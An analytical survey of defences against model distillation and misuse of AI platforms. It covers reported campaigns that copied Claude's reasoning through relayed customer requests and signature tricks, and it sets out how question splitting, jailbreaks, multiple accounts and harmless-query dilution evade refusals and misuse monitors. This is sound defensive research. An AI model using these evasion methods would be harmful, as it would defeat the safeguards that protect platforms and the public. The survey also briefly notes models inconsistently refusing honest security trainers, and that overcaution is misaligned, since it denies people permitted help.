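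The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a laboratory gained, because some exchanges produce training examples while others grade answers or clean data. Anthropic later reported that distillation significantly improved models in its own experiments with fewer exchanges than the campaigns it described that September. The smallest of those campaigns had over 400,000 exchanges, so it remains unclear whether 150,000 would be enough. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the published figures do not measure distillation's overall importance to Chinese AI.

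Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation because the laboratories compete with it. It also supports limits on chip exports to China, and the February report argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for them. Fortune (2026) asked where "industry standard practice begins". Anthropic objects to rivals distilling Claude without permission and through fraud. The fraud is easier to establish than the distillation, because an account with a false identity breaks the rules of access whether or not anyone trains a model on its answers.

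### Copying through other people's questions

By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) had attributed further campaigns to seven laboratories: the original three, Alibaba, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Xiaomi and SenseTime. Alibaba's was the largest Anthropic had measured, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. The average workload per account varied widely across four of the campaigns.

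| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | 1 day | About 860 |
| Zhipu, extracting reasoning | 770,609 | 273 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relaying customers' requests | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 days | About 6 |

A daily limit of 500 would have slowed Alibaba without inconveniencing most honest users, but the limit would have had to be about five to slow Moonshot.

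Moonshot's queries would also have passed most tests of content, because real customers wrote them. According to Anthropic, Moonshot secretly forwarded requests meant for its own model, Kimi, to Claude, presented Claude's answers to customers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of them for training. Moonshot therefore didn't need the cryptography that Canetti and Karchmer used to make a copier's queries look ordinary. DeepSeek forwarded selected customers' requests in the same way, and Xiaomi replayed its customers' saved conversations through Claude. A platform can detect little of this from queries alone, so it must rely on the accounts and the network.

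The customers were honest users, and the relays exposed their data to a company they had not chosen. Anthropic found names, email addresses, company documents and working passwords in the forwarded requests. Proxy services also use stolen credentials, so a legitimate business may find a copier's traffic on its account.

SenseTime avoided much of the risk of detection by buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. According to Anthropic, MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, apparently to collect customers' exchanges with them. Even detecting every account used for copying would not stop a laboratory from buying answers that honest users had already received.

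Banning accounts had limited effect on operators of this size. Anthropic shut down a pool of nearly 5,000 Alibaba accounts, but the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. The banned accounts had used home internet connections, disposable emails and virtual payment cards. In Lee's simulation, a campaign gives up after losing 70% of its accounts, but Alibaba had evidently prepared for a bigger loss. The second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Attribution is difficult because accounts that share a proxy network may be working for different laboratories. Anthropic now tries to identify the organisation behind a group of accounts before acting, so that it can remove the whole operation at once.

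### Making the answers less useful

Anthropic also began showing summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the raw text, because summaries are less useful for training. Claude returns a "thinking signature" with each summary, which lets the service look up the hidden reasoning later so that a program can continue the conversation. Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these signatures, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into the full text. Another laboratory asked Claude to "translate" its earlier reasoning into other languages. One laboratory ran over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

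With its Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning, because copiers were using such edits to expose that reasoning. The restriction also blocks honest developers who want to correct an earlier message, but Anthropic can apply it without deciding who is honest. Anthropic does make that judgement when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. It can then ask users to verify their identity, and it bans accounts that fail.

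Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, estimates from early evidence that new methods have cut the data that copiers collect by 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) gives the same range for reasoning alone. These estimates can include only the copying that Anthropic recognises, so a campaign that became harder to detect would also look like a reduction. A 90% cut in Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would leave about 15 million, almost as many as in all three original campaigns combined, while a 99% cut would leave about 1.5 million.

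### Sharing evidence between companies

Better defences at one company can send copiers to another. Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity abilities of Anthropic's Fable model. When Fable's safeguards hindered this, it switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model, because its staff judged their safeguards weaker. Anthropic says that OpenAI has been drawing attention to distillation since early 2025 and that Google published a threat tracker on it in 2026.

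Anthropic shares technical indicators, such as addresses and patterns of requests, with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. This helps most when a copier divides its work so that each company sees only a small part. If 900 accounts using one template are split evenly across three platforms, each platform sees only 300, but together the platforms can see all 900 and that the three groups started on the same day. Sharing can also spread mistakes. Home internet connections used as proxies belong to real households, so an honest user whose address reaches a shared list could lose access to several services at once.

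In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) accused six firms of copying American models, including Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Five of the six are also on Anthropic's list, and the sixth is StepFun. The agencies advise companies to compare evidence across model providers, cloud platforms and resellers. They also advise watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance and for subscriptions with far more traffic than one person could produce.

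The advisory goes further than Anthropic by calling distillation the core of these firms' development strategy and saying that the Chinese government probably knows about it. It wrongly lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions of its models.

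The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected copiers, but they report that copiers have sophisticated systems for checking answer quality and detecting such countermeasures. An honest customer under suspicion would probably have no such system and might rely on the altered answer.

### A defence that treats every user alike

MISLEADER, by Cheng and colleagues, avoids this problem by giving everybody the same altered model, an image classifier that agrees with the original on ordinary pictures but is hard to imitate. Unlike many earlier defences, it does not assume that copiers' queries look unusual, because a copier may have data much like the platform's own.

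To train the replacement, the platform simulates a copier. It crops, flips and recolours its own training pictures to stand in for the copier's queries, and trains the simulated copier on the replacement's answers. The platform then adjusts the replacement so that its predictions stay close to the original's on ordinary pictures but move away from the copier's on the altered ones. It repeats these steps many times, does the same for two more networks of different designs, and averages the predictions of all three.

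The table shows results for two sets of small photographs. "Scores" means the copier used the confidence given for each class, and "labels" means it used only the top answer. All the copies use the same network design.

| Dataset | Accuracy for honest users | Copy from scores | Copy from labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 94.9% | 87.4% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-10, MISLEADER | 95.5% | 40.7% | 71.0% |
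| CIFAR-100, original | 76.7% | 58.7% | 72.6% |
| CIFAR-100, MISLEADER | 78.2% | 15.3% | 55.8% |

Honest users gain a little accuracy, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to combining several networks. But the same combination without the defence might have been more accurate still, so the comparison with a single original network could hide a loss of accuracy caused by the defence. The platform also has to train three networks against simulated copiers and run all three for every query.

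The protection is weaker than it appears from the scores column, because a copier who receives scores can ignore them and use only the labels. Against the better of the two attacks, the defence lowers the copy's accuracy by about 16 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17 on CIFAR-100. This is still useful, and it doesn't require honest users to pass a check or risk a mistaken suspension.

Such a defence is harder to use with language models, because a copier wants the same text that an honest user asks for. A platform can hide the reasoning and still give a useful answer, as Anthropic does with Claude. Hiding the reasoning should hurt a copier most in subjects such as mathematics, where the steps are more useful for training than the result. But a copier who wants to improve a coding model still receives the finished program.

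## Making suspicious queries cost more computation

A platform can also return its normal answers but require users to do some computation before reading them, a technique called proof of work. Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, proposed requiring more work from users whose queries reveal more about the model. They report that honest users wait at most twice as long as before, while copying the model takes up to 100 times as long. Both figures depend on the queries users send.

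### From junk mail to model extraction

The idea goes back to *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1992), in which Dwork and Naor proposed that anyone sending an email should first compute a "pricing function" of the message, its destination and the time. Computing the function takes moderate effort and checking the result takes almost none, for example ten seconds versus a hundredth of a second. Each message needs its own computation, so someone writing to a friend would hardly notice the delay, but sending a million messages would keep one computer busy for almost four months. Dwork and Naor preferred this to postage because they did not want notes between friends to cost money.

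Dziedzic and colleagues use a later puzzle, Hashcash, which relies on a hash function to turn any text into a string of bits that looks random. The platform sends a text, and the user tries different endings until the hash of the combined text begins with *k* zeros. This takes 2^*k* tries on average, but the platform can check the solution with one hash. Twenty zeros take about a million tries, and each additional zero doubles that number. About one user in 20 needs more than three times the average number of tries.

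Economists would call the puzzle an ordeal, a burden that people must bear to get a benefit and that helps nobody else. *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) gives the example of a welfare payment worth 100 units of wellbeing to one applicant and 10 to another. A tedious procedure that takes 11 units of wellbeing from each deters only the second. Waiting time sorts patients in the same way. *Strategic sorting* (Zeckhauser, 2020) observes that the patients most willing to wait are those who benefit most.

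If a machine learning platform gives every user equally hard puzzles, it can screen out the wrong people, because the puzzles, like a flat fee, drive away students before copiers. To meet the separation condition, the platform needs a way to give copiers much harder puzzles.

### Measuring what a query reveals

Dziedzic and colleagues measure leakage with PATE, a method from privacy research. The platform splits its training data into separate parts and trains a "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on every query. If nearly all agree, the answer depends little on any one part of the data and reveals little about it. If they disagree, a small part of the data could have decided the answer, so the query has a higher "privacy cost".

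This cost depends on how likely random noise in the vote counts would be to change the winner. With two classes, the probability is

½ erfc((*n*₁ − *n*₂)/2*σ*)

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the votes, *σ* is the amount of noise, and erfc is a function that falls quickly from 1 towards 0 as the lead grows. With 250 teachers and a *σ* of 10, the probability is 24% for a vote of 130 to 120 and practically zero for 240 to 10. The teachers only do the measuring, and the user still receives the original model's answer.

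In effect, the method detects unfamiliar queries. Teachers trained only on digits would give conflicting labels to a photograph of a dog, but also to an honest user's badly smudged 7.

The platform sets the puzzle's difficulty by comparing a user's total privacy cost with the total expected of an honest user after the same number of queries, which it estimates from honest users' records. If *x* is the difference between the two totals, the puzzle should take about 1.0075^*x* seconds. A difference of 100 gives two seconds, 500 gives 42 seconds and 1,000 gives 29 minutes. The difference counts in either direction, so an honest user who sends only very clear digits, and so reveals unusually little, also gets harder puzzles.

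This formula alone cannot have produced the published results. In one test, a copier's total was 2,725 above the honest user's, and the formula would turn that difference into a puzzle lasting 22 years. But all 10,000 queries reportedly took under six hours, so the experiments must have capped the difficulty or measured the difference in some other way.

### What honest users and copiers paid

The tests used image classifiers for handwritten digits, house numbers and everyday objects. The table shows how many times longer the queries took with puzzles than without.

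| User | Digits | House numbers | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest user | 1.14 | 1.03 | 1.23 |
| Copier with the right kind of pictures (MixMatch) | 1.14 | 1.03 | 1.24 |
| Copier with unrelated pictures (KnockoffNets) | 289 | 40 | 161 |
| Copier with generated pictures (DataFree) | 19 | 4.8 | 9.2 |

The hundredfold increase applies only to copiers who send unrelated pictures. A copier using MixMatch had to do no more computation than an honest user and made the best copies, with accuracies of 99.5%, 97.2% and 91.7%. MixMatch needs only about 8,000 answers because it also learns from an equal number of similar unlabeled pictures. Dziedzic and colleagues note that a copier may be unable to collect these. That is plausible for medical scans but much less so for pictures of everyday objects.

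Copiers with unrelated pictures can sometimes avoid the puzzles by choosing pictures the teachers agree on. When Dziedzic and colleagues gave a copier the exact privacy cost of every picture, the puzzles made copying a house-number model take only 16% longer, and the copy was 88% accurate. Copying digit and object models still took hundreds of times as long. A real copier would have to guess the privacy costs, because computing them requires the training data.

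The figures for honest users also seem to leave out a large delay. Classifying 64 house numbers took 0.25 seconds without measuring leakage and 2.17 seconds when leakage was measured. The times "without puzzles" match the slower rate, so they apparently include the measurement. Compared with an undefended service, honest users would wait about 2.5 times as long for digits, five times as long for objects and nine times as long for house numbers. A platform could shorten the wait by running the teachers in parallel, but would have to pay for the hardware. To defend a language model this way, it would have to train and run dozens more.

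### Many machines and many accounts

Suppose a query normally takes 0.1 seconds. An honest user's 100 queries take 10 seconds, or 20 if the puzzle doubles the time per query, which is a noticeable delay. If the puzzle makes a copier's queries take a hundred times as long, 100,000 of them take a million seconds, or about 11.6 days on one machine. Split across 1,000 machines, they take under 17 minutes. The total work is still 278 machine-hours, but at five cents per machine-hour, renting the machines costs only $14.

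Splitting queries across several accounts reduces the total computation, because each new account starts with a clean record. If each of a copier's 1,000 queries raised *x* by 1 and came with its own puzzle, the formula gives about 66 hours of computing for one account. Ten accounts sending 100 queries each would need 25 minutes in total, and 100 accounts would need 17 minutes. The copiers of Claude had thousands of accounts. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) reports the same weakness in PRADA and a later detector, SEAT, which both rely on the assumption that one account carries out the whole extraction.

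Dziedzic and colleagues reply that the platform could base each puzzle's difficulty on the leakage of that query alone, so an attacker would gain nothing by splitting the work. They did not test this. An honest user who sent a single odd picture would have to solve a hard puzzle, and the platform would lose the evidence that builds up over many queries.

### Stolen machines and the value of a reputation

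A copier may not even have to pay the $14 if the puzzles can be solved on other people's infected computers. Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work*, considered spammers who do this. They estimated that spammers could control a million machines, and that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists. For spam to fall to 1% of legitimate email, each infected machine could send no more than 250 emails a day, so each puzzle would have to take 346 seconds.

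That limit is only about four times the average honest use, and many honest users are far from average. Laurie and Clayton examined about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The daily limit would have stopped 1.56% of them from sending all their email. An hourly limit is more realistic, because many people switch on their computers only shortly before sending, and it would have affected 13% of the customers.

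Even if spammers had to buy their own machines, the puzzles would need to take 43 seconds to make spam unprofitable at the highest prices spammers had charged. A machine could then send 2,000 emails a day, 33 times the average. But spammers would buy fast machines, while honest users would use what they had. Dwork, Goldberg and Naor, in *On Memory-Bound Functions for Fighting Spam*, proposed puzzles that depend on memory speed, which varies less than processor speed. According to Laurie and Clayton, these puzzles still take four times as long on the slowest machines as on the fastest, which reduces the margin from 33 times the average to about eight.

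Liu (2007), in *The Economics of Proof-of-Work*, argued that the difficulty of the puzzles can depend on the sender's reputation. New senders and those recently caught sending spam get hard puzzles, while senders with a good record get easy ones. Liu simulated this with a filter that caught 99% of spam and mistook 1% of legitimate email for spam. On average, a spam email took 349 seconds of work and a legitimate one took 52, so an honest user's computer could send about 1,660 emails a day. The 52 seconds probably reflect the filter's mistakes, because each one gives an honest sender hard puzzles for a while.

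Liu gives newcomers the hardest puzzles first, whereas Dziedzic and colleagues start them with the easiest. Starting with the hardest removes the advantage of opening new accounts, but honest newcomers have to do the extra computation too. Liu could justify this because over 95% of email from unfamiliar addresses was malicious. A platform whose new users are mostly honest would drive many of them away. A reputation system also needs quick feedback. Liu assumes that an infected machine can be detected within minutes, while Lee's investigators typically took about 90 days to identify a copying session.

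### Puzzles for language models

In *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) tested puzzles on agents, programs that use a language model to browse websites and carry out tasks. They rejected Hashcash because attackers can solve it cheaply on graphics processors or infected machines, and because some agents cannot run the necessary software. Their puzzles make the agent's language model generate a lot of text. Each puzzle is a list of clues, and the first letters of the answers spell a word. For example, "isles" is spelled by the answers to clues about the epic of the siege of Troy (*Iliad*), the layering of social classes (stratification), the simplest straight figure (line), anthropologists' immersive method (ethnography) and the study of society (sociology).

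Solving the puzzles cost the agent up to 9.2 times as much as generating them cost the website, but this ratio does not measure how well the puzzles separate malicious users from honest ones. An honest user's agent incurs the same cost per visit as a scraper's, so the puzzles mainly penalise agents that make many visits. The puzzles are also much harder for people. Participants took 11 minutes to solve them partially, while a browsing agent solved them all in two to five minutes. Kumar and colleagues therefore suggest letting people log in instead.

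The puzzles are meant to protect websites from scraping and overload, not to stop model extraction. A laboratory that wanted to copy Claude could solve them with its own model. The tests used models from early 2025, such as o3 and Claude 3.7, and newer models may need less text to find the answers.

### Prices, rate limits and deposits

A platform can make querying more burdensome without using puzzles. The table compares how four measures would affect the honest user, who makes 100 queries, and the copier, who makes 100,000. The amounts are illustrative.

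| Measure | Honest user | Copier with one account | Copier with 100 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cent per query | $1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Limit of 1,000 queries a day | No effect | 100 days | 1 day |
| $100 deposit per account | Returned, unless wrongly accused | $100 at risk | $10,000 at risk |
| Calibrated puzzles | 10 extra seconds | 11.6 days on one machine | Much less, as each record starts clean |

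Of these measures, only a price per query is unaffected by the number of accounts or machines a user has. The platform also keeps the money, whereas the computation spent on a puzzle benefits nobody. But at one cent each, the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first report would have cost $160,000, which a large laboratory could easily afford.

Rate limits don't burden most honest users, but they depend on the platform knowing who is behind each account. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) recommends limiting queries to prevent language models from revealing their training text, and assumes the platform can attribute queries to individuals. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (2026) describes tools that weaken this assumption. They manage login credentials and schedule requests across accounts to get free use of language models.

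Deposits cost honest users little as long as the platform returns them. *ZK API Usage Credits* (Crapis and Buterin, 2026) proposes a system in which users deposit money in a blockchain contract and then query a model anonymously. Part of the deposit pays for the queries. The platform can destroy the rest, called the "policy stake", if the user breaks its rules, for example by asking for instructions to build a weapon. The platform cannot keep the money it destroys, so it has no financial reason to make false accusations, and a public record shows how often it destroys stakes.

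A deposit separates users only as well as the platform's detector does. The detector in the earlier example flags 99% of malicious users and 1% of honest ones, so a $100 deposit would cost a malicious user $99 on average and an honest user $1. That is a far better ratio than a flat fee could achieve. But malicious users are so rare in that example that the platform would destroy almost $1 million of honest users' money and only $9,900 of malicious users' money.

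## Harmful projects divided into harmless-looking questions

The threat of losing a deposit or an account deters only users whose queries the platform can recognise as breaking its rules. Malicious users can avoid sending such queries by question splitting, in which they divide a project the platform would refuse into questions that each look acceptable, then combine the answers themselves.

Suppose a payroll service refuses to reveal anyone's salary but gives totals for groups. A user asks for the total pay of a department of ten, and later for the total without one of its members. An accountant might ask either question, but the difference between the answers is that member's salary. A better filter for single queries would not help, because each query is harmless on its own.

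### What permitted answers give away

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) calls such queries "mosaic prompts". It also proves that a filter cannot reliably judge a model's answers by their meaning if the user can have the model encode them. When the filter cannot decode the answers, any harmless-looking text might be a forbidden one, so a filter that had to block every forbidden answer would have to block everything. The proof assumes a model that can apply any code without mistakes, which real models cannot do. But splitting a harmful project into questions works without codes, and the paper concludes that platforms should rely on the usual tools of computer security, such as access controls and user monitoring.

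Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measured how much permitted answers help someone infer a forbidden one. Let *p* be the probability that a malicious user gives to the correct forbidden answer before querying the platform, and *p′* the probability afterwards. The leakage, in bits, is

*p′* log₂(*p′*/*p*)

A rise from 50% to 100% counts as a leak of 1 bit. Multiplying by *p′* gives little weight to answers that leave the user almost as ignorant as before. For example, rises from 10% to 90% and from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, but the first counts as a leak of 2.9 bits and the second as 0.03 bits.

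Glukhov and colleagues prove that if each answer leaks at most *ε* bits on average, whatever the user asks or already believes, then *k* answers leak at most *kε* bits, plus a term for how much the answers depend on one another. If that term is zero, a cap of 0.01 bit per answer allows up to 1 bit after 100 answers. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely possible answers, or to raise the user's confidence from 25% to about 69% on a question with four.

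The extra term is zero if someone who already knew the forbidden fact could learn nothing about one answer from the others. This happens when the forbidden fact alone determines every answer, or when the other factors affecting each answer are independent across answers. The leakage can be lower than *kε*, for instance if many answers repeat the same hint.

The payroll service violates the condition because someone who knew the salary could work out one total from the other. Each total alone leaks close to zero bits about the salary, but the two together reveal it. Giving the same total every time someone asks doesn't prevent this. A skilled attacker looks for such combinations when splitting up a project, so adding up the leaks can badly understate the danger.

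To enforce a cap, Glukhov and colleagues propose that the platform return its real answer with a fixed probability and otherwise return nothing. The probability is the cap, *ε*, divided by the leakage of the most revealing answer. If that answer would leak 0.5 bits and the cap is 0.01 bits, the platform answers only 2% of queries. That rate applies to every query the rule covers, including those that leak nothing. Keeping the total below 1 bit over 1,000 questions instead of 100 would reduce the rate to 0.2%.

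A cleverer rule could do better, but an honest user who wants to know the same thing as a malicious one could still learn little more than the cap allows, apart from information that points to harmless conclusions. The platform would also need to know what malicious users already believe, so the theory is more useful for showing how much a guarantee would limit what honest users can learn than for running a service.

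### Measuring uplift and detectability

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test for defences against question splitting. Its questions must be too hard for weak models without safeguards, because otherwise a malicious user would not need the platform. Strong models with safeguards must also refuse them, because otherwise the user would not need to split them, and a monitor would have no reason to flag anyone who asked them directly. Earlier tests did not meet the second requirement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a widely used set on hazardous knowledge.

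Brown and colleagues generated 4,800 candidate questions. They kept a question only if Claude refused it, the strong models that did answer it agreed on the answer, and weak models usually got it wrong. This left 50 multiple-choice questions on biology, along with some on cybersecurity.

Uplift here means the share of questions that a malicious user answers correctly with the strong model's help, minus the share that the weak model gets right alone. In the tests, the weak model split each question, sent the parts to the strong model and combined the answers. With GPT-5 as the strong model, asking directly produced 1% correct answers, the best jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) 19%, and splitting 51%. If the weak model alone scored 25%, as guessing among four options would, the uplift from splitting would be 26 percentage points.

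Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, splitting and the best jailbreak both scored about two thirds. Splitting therefore had the clearest advantage against a model that was good at refusing. Answering 50 multiple-choice questions is still far from completing a harmful project.

The detectability test measures how well a monitor can tell the parts of refused questions from the parts of similar questions that models answer freely. The measure is the AUC, the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on split questions. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these scores to 0.89 and 0.76.

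The stateful monitor scores every prompt a user has sent, across all conversations, and keeps the 30 most suspicious for a language model to read together. A user could easily defeat a monitor that read only the latest prompts by sending harmless queries to push the revealing ones out of view. Reading the 30 prompts together raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with a large model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard.

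A platform cannot tell from an AUC alone how many honest users it would block. If the scores of honest and malicious users followed bell curves of equal width, a monitor with an AUC of 0.86 would catch only about 21% of malicious users while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The monitor still fails when malicious users mix in enough harmless queries to raise its false positives, or when they spread their queries over accounts that the platform cannot link.

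### Flagging the right user at the right time

Later monitors have scored better. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor set-ups on simulated conversations with AI agents. In 582 of these conversations, a harmful project was split into smaller requests, with a median of seven per project. The monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95.

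However, the AUC does not measure when a flag comes. Timing matters because a late flag cannot undo the theft of data, and an early one stops a user who has not yet done anything wrong. Pramod and colleagues also checked whether each monitor's first flag fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the project, typically a span of about ten messages. All the monitors did poorly on this measure, even with a threshold that let them flag up to 10% of harmless conversations.

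*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) keeps a list for each user of what the model has already provided. Experts first write down the components that each kind of harmful project needs. After every session, a language model checks which of these the answers supplied and adds them to the user's list. Harmless sessions don't change the list, so they can't dilute the evidence. The platform flags the user when the list covers a large enough share of the components for any project.

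On 336 test cases, Magnet found 75.0% of the malicious ones, compared with 44.6% for a monitor that judged each session separately. About 95% of its flags were correct, based on the published scores. If half the cases were malicious, it wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the honest ones. At these rates, in a population of a million users that included 100 malicious ones, it would flag 75 malicious users and about 36,000 honest ones. It also misses any project that the experts did not think of.

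Magnet deliberately ignores what users say about their purpose, because they can say anything. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026), Mai, Gausen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute measured how much a stated purpose affects the model itself. They wrote two versions of each twelve-prompt sequence, one stating a criminal aim and the other giving an innocent reason, such as preparing a talk on security.

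The innocent wording raised the average score by 0.86 for usable material and by 1.20 for information, on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 6. Both versions divided the project into the same steps, so the comparison measures only the effect of wording, although Mai and colleagues present it as an effect of splitting. The models gave little help with either wording, and overall 88.5% of responses scored 1 or 2 for usable material, meaning a refusal or generic information. Mai and colleagues tested only simple splits and basic jailbreaks, so a more skilful user might get more help.

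Models sometimes inferred malicious intent from a user's earlier prompts. One model refused a prompt for this reason but answered the same prompt in another run. An honest security trainer who asked the same questions would be just as likely to be refused.

### Why a platform may not need to catch every query

A monitor that misses most harmful queries may still be good enough if a harmful project requires many such queries. Ryan Greenblatt, with contributions from Buck Shlegeris, makes this argument in Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*. Greenblatt assumes that a small group trying to build a biological weapon would need the equivalent of many hours of expert advice, which would take hundreds or even thousands of queries.

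Suppose human experts can read the most suspicious 0.1% of queries, and this catches a given harmful query only 5% of the time. If a project takes 100 harmful queries, the chance that the user finishes it without being caught is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. One catch is enough for the platform to ban the user and report them to the police.

Greenblatt's plan puts biology questions on a separate service, where users show a passport and pay perhaps five times the usual price. Several different monitors check the queries. The plan tolerates more missed queries about cybercrime, because there the model mainly makes existing criminals' work cheaper. Greenblatt suggests that keeping harmful queries below about 100,000 might be enough to hold the damage under $100 million.

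At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an honest biologist who sends 1,000 queries has a 63% chance of having at least one flagged and read by an expert. A flag must therefore lead to a review, as in Greenblatt's plan, rather than an immediate ban. To recognize a split project, the reviewer also has to read the user's other queries, since the flagged one may look harmless on its own.

The calculation also assumes that the monitors' misses are independent. Suppose half of malicious users have found a wording that the monitors never catch, and the monitors catch the other half's queries 10% of the time. The average catch rate is still 5% per query, but after 100 queries the platform has caught only half of the users. Greenblatt answers that users cannot try many wordings on the platform without getting banned. But they can practise on copies of the defences built from open models, and he wants the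 platform's own testers to try this.

Even a 0.6% chance of escape matters if enough people try. With 200 attempts, about one would succeed on average. Greenblatt proposes that the platform close the service or make its monitoring much more reliable once more than three police investigations are open.

### When a few queries are enough

The argument weakens quickly as the number of queries falls.

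| Harmful queries needed | Chance of catching the user at 5% per query | Rate per query needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 4.5% |
| 30 | 79% | 14% |
| 7 | 30% | 48% |
| 2 | 10% | 90% |

Greenblatt mentions the possibility that between one and 30 very good answers could be dangerous. He thinks so few answers probably wouldn't help much with a biological weapon, but acknowledges that his argument may depend on this.

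Recent tests use far fewer than 100 requests. Pramod's conversations have a median of seven, and *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) splits 253 harmful agent tasks into an average of six parts. These tasks are much smaller than a weapons programme, so they don't refute Greenblatt's estimate. But he assumes that the model gives advice over many exchanges, whereas an agent can now carry out many steps after a single request. Pramod and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone has doubled about every seven months. If the number of requests needed for a project halved at the same pace, 100 requests would fall to about six in 28 months.

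A single request can still produce a lot of evidence, because an agent that takes 100 steps to complete it gives the monitor 100 actions to check. But the steps follow one another quickly and share the same cover story, so a monitor that misses one is likely to miss the next. The platform also has to check the steps while the agent is working, because by the next day the project would be finished.

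### Users with many accounts

Greenblatt's argument works only if a ban ends the project. If a malicious user sends each of 100 queries from a different account, a 5% catch rate gets about five accounts banned, and the user can ask those five questions again from new accounts. This is why he wants platforms to require passports, though he accepts that a platform may be unable to do so for its main service.

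Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, studied what a platform could achieve if it understood every request perfectly but could not tell which accounts belonged to the same person. Suppose a project needs three pieces of code. For each piece, the platform receives one request from the malicious user and ten equivalent requests from honest users. To be certain of stopping the project, the platform must refuse all 11 requests for one of the pieces, ten of them honest. To stop it half the time, it can toss a coin and refuse all 11 on heads, which costs honest users five refusals on average. In general, if the platform refuses *B* honest requests on average, the malicious user succeeds with probability

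1 − *B*/*D*

where *D* is the number of honest requests for the least requested piece. No amount of computing improves on this, because the platform does not know who will combine the answers.

The platform can screen users much better if honest users keep the same accounts while malicious users open new ones. It can then refuse each new account's first request for one piece that the harmful project needs. In the data that Sun and colleagues collected, this stopped every project and refused only about 0.8% of honest requests for the same pieces. But malicious users succeeded 37% of the time if they could make two attempts at each piece, and 92% of the time with 16 attempts. Each refusal helps the user work out which requests get through, but the platform never finds out whether the user it refused was malicious.

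Sun and colleagues tested ten policies, including one with no defence, on 91 programming tasks that models refuse when asked directly. To be acceptable, a policy could refuse at most 1% of honest requests for pieces of these tasks and 0.5% of unrelated requests. No policy stopped the harmful projects within these limits, and the best one that met them still let 97.6% succeed on tasks similar to those used for training. A policy that recorded exactly what every answer provided, across all accounts, stopped every project but refused 22% of honest requests for the same pieces. It refused no unrelated requests, so the share of all honest requests it refused would depend on how many were for those pieces.

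Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. Their monitor sorts similar conversations from different accounts into groups as they arrive. When a group accumulates enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations together. The monitor adds almost no delay to about 99% of requests. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) describes a similar approach, which retrieves related queries from other sessions before classifying a new one.

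The table compares the grouping monitor with one that reads each conversation separately. A project counts as caught if the monitor refuses any part of it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Projects caught, grouping monitor | Projects caught, separate reading | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 81–87% | 75% | About 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | 66% | 55% | About 1.5% |

The advantage is modest. With 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones, a system with a 1.5% false positive rate would wrongly refuse about 400 harmless conversations. Real traffic probably contains a much smaller share of malicious users.

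The two studies differ mainly in the honest traffic they used. The harmless conversations in the grouping test came from ordinary coding and web tasks, so few honest users were doing the same work as the malicious ones. Sun and colleagues filled their test with honest requests for exactly the same pieces that the malicious projects needed. When they adapted the grouping method to this test, it stopped no projects within their limits. Grouping is therefore likely to work best on projects whose parts are unusual, and worst on those that use common programming tasks.

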